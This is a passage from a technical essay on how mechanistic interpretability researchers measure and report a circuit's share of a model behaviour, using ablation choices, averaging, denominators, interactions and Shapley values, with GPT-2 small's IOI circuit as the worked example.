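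The choice of replacement values matters even more when a researcher keeps a circuit and ablates everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases when zeros replaced the rest of the model, but in only 3% with resampled values. When the circuit itself was removed, zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven points of each other. Zeroing everything outside a circuit also removes contributions that oppose the answer, so the circuit can look better for reasons unrelated to what it computes.

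Rankings can be more stable than percentages, but they can still change with the replacement value. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 groups of components, and the first MLP came top whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value from another prompt. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by single ablations to find the IOI backup heads, the ROC-AUC was 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation.

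Miller and colleagues argue that the value substituted for an ablated activation helps define the task. Their clearest example is a tiny compiled transformer that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling the connection's value from another input therefore leaves the position information intact and gives the connection no credit, while setting the value to zero destroys that information and makes the connection necessary. Both results are valid, so the researcher has to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task.

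### Prompts and averages

In the original test, the IOI circuit preserved 87% of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues got lower scores when they used resample ablation or ablated every token position. The median score was well above 100% when they ablated connections, rather than whole heads, at the positions the circuit specifies. The circuit also scored higher on prompts that mention the repeated name first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John...") than on those that mention it second.

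A circuit's score also depends on whether a researcher averages across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the intact model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit alone gives 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25 = 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit, and that a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

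*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that importance scores in GPT-2 small vary from one input to another even with exact patching, so this variation isn't just an error of the fast gradient methods. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) adds that the circuit itself can change when researchers rephrase the prompts or draw new ones from the same source. An average share reported without a measure of spread may therefore describe few of the individual prompts.

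### What counts as 100%

Removing the three name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28, which is 11% of the intact model's 2.57 and 22% of the 1.30 lost when all eleven heads are removed. If a researcher instead ablates each of the eleven heads separately and adds up the effects, the name movers account for 45% of the total. Any of these percentages could easily be described as "the name movers' share of the behaviour".

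Many studies use the fully ablated model as the zero point. With $m(C)$ for the performance when only the components in $C$ are active, $M$ for the full set of components and $\bar C$ for those outside $C$, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)} .$$

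A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. A circuit containing only P has a faithfulness of 1 but a completeness of 0.8, because B can still produce 8 points when P is removed.

Shares can exceed 100% even with a common denominator. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit causes 129% of the damage from ablating all 144 heads (4.75/3.68), since the other heads do harm once the circuit is gone. Dividing instead by the sum of the two groups' separate effects, 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19, gives the circuit 77% and the other heads 23%. These shares add up to 100% by construction, and they hide an interaction of −2.52.

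The cap in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' net score also avoids figures above 100%, which is sensible for choosing between circuits. But reporting a capped 100% as the circuit's share would wrongly suggest that removing the circuit has the same effect as removing everything.

Some of the damage from ablating a circuit may also be unrelated to the behaviour. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, correct for this by subtracting the damage caused by ablating a random set with the same number of components of each type. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 20% without the circuit, and from 80% to 50% without the random set. The raw share is 60/80 = 75%, and the corrected share is (60 − 30)/80 ≈ 38%.

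### Treating a whole mechanism as the unit

If a researcher counts P and B as a single mechanism, removing it, restoring it and calculating its Shapley value all give it the full 10 points. Grouping works when the components inside the group interact with one another but not with anything outside it. It suits a developer who wants to remove a capability and does not need to divide the credit further.

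The problem returns when mechanisms share components. In the earlier example, head A finds a name, and either of two later heads, C and D, can copy it to the output for 10 points. A researcher might describe this as two mechanisms, A with C and A with D. Removing either mechanism also removes A, so each removal lowers the score by 10 points, for a total of 20. Grouping C and D removes the redundancy, but A and the group still depend on each other, so removing either one still lowers the score by 10 points. Only a single group of all three heads avoids the interaction, and it doesn't show how each head contributes.

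The IOI circuit has the same structure. The S-inhibition heads steer both the name movers and their backups, so a group of name movers and backups still interacts with earlier heads. Enlarging the group to the whole circuit doesn't solve this, because the circuit interacts strongly with the other 118 heads.

Different tasks also share components. Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks in five models and measured how much accuracy fell when they ablated a task's own circuit or another task's. When they used EAP-IG to find circuits of attention heads and MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's. A component that receives a large share of the credit for one behaviour may therefore be doing processing that the model needs for almost everything.

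Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied from prompt to prompt. Typically, only 3.9% of the neurons in one prompt's circuit appeared in the circuits for at least half of the prompts. Using smaller units therefore makes it easier to separate tasks but harder to say which units make up the mechanism.

A search may not identify a unique group either. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves credit from layer to layer. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had one of 0.56. Bayat Makou and colleagues found interchangeable circuits, and giving each its own share would count the same mechanism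 more than once.

Researchers must also say whether the group consists of components or connections. In the same study, keeping every outgoing connection from a circuit's components, instead of only those the search selected, raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Axioms, purposes or interactions

Ghorbani and Zou choose a rule by its axioms, which commits the researcher to the Shapley value before there are any results. But the axioms don't specify the measure or the replacement values, and they give B 40% of the credit whether the aim is to explain the intact model or to predict the effect of a deletion.

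Alternatively, a researcher can choose a rule by its purpose, as Li and Janson do with optimal ablation. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the step that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation for one who takes that step as given. But a researcher could measure several shares and then find a purpose for the most impressive one. Stating the purpose before running the experiment reduces this risk, but shares calculated for different purposes still can't go in the same ranking.

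*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* argues for reporting interactions as findings. It cites a study of stomach infections in which drinking alcohol appeared to cause infection in younger people but prevent it in older ones. A single average over all ages would hide this difference, which is the most useful result. An average would also hide that the effect of the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit reverses once the circuit is removed.

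This position has practical limits. The paper concedes that measuring interactions doesn't remove the need to search through combinations. Interactions are also hard to interpret unless the components form distinct functional groups, as they happen to do in the IOI circuit. An engineer deciding which layer to prune next still needs one number for each layer.

For two mechanisms, there is little reason to publish only a share. Four runs over the prompts give the scores with both mechanisms, with each alone and with neither, and a reader can use these scores to calculate the shares under most of the rules. Holding the backup dormant requires one more run. With dozens of mechanisms, a researcher may be able to measure only one number for each, and should then choose the rule based on what the number will be used for.

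### What a report of a share must state

The IOI circuit's 129% illustrates the details that a reader needs:

| Detail | The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Unit | 26 attention heads, ablated as one group at all token positions |
| Rule | Removal from the intact model, with later components free to respond |
| Measure | Average logit difference between the two names |
| Replacement | Each head's output on a prompt with three unrelated names |
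| Prompts and uncertainty | 1,000 prompt pairs; 95% confidence interval of ±0.14 around the effect |
| Effect and denominator | 4.75, divided by the 3.68 lost when all 144 heads are ablated |
| Interaction with the rest | −2.52 between the circuit and the other 118 heads |

The absolute effects matter more than the percentage because a reader can combine them with the interaction to calculate the circuit's share under other rules, such as 61% once the other heads are removed or 95% by Shapley value.
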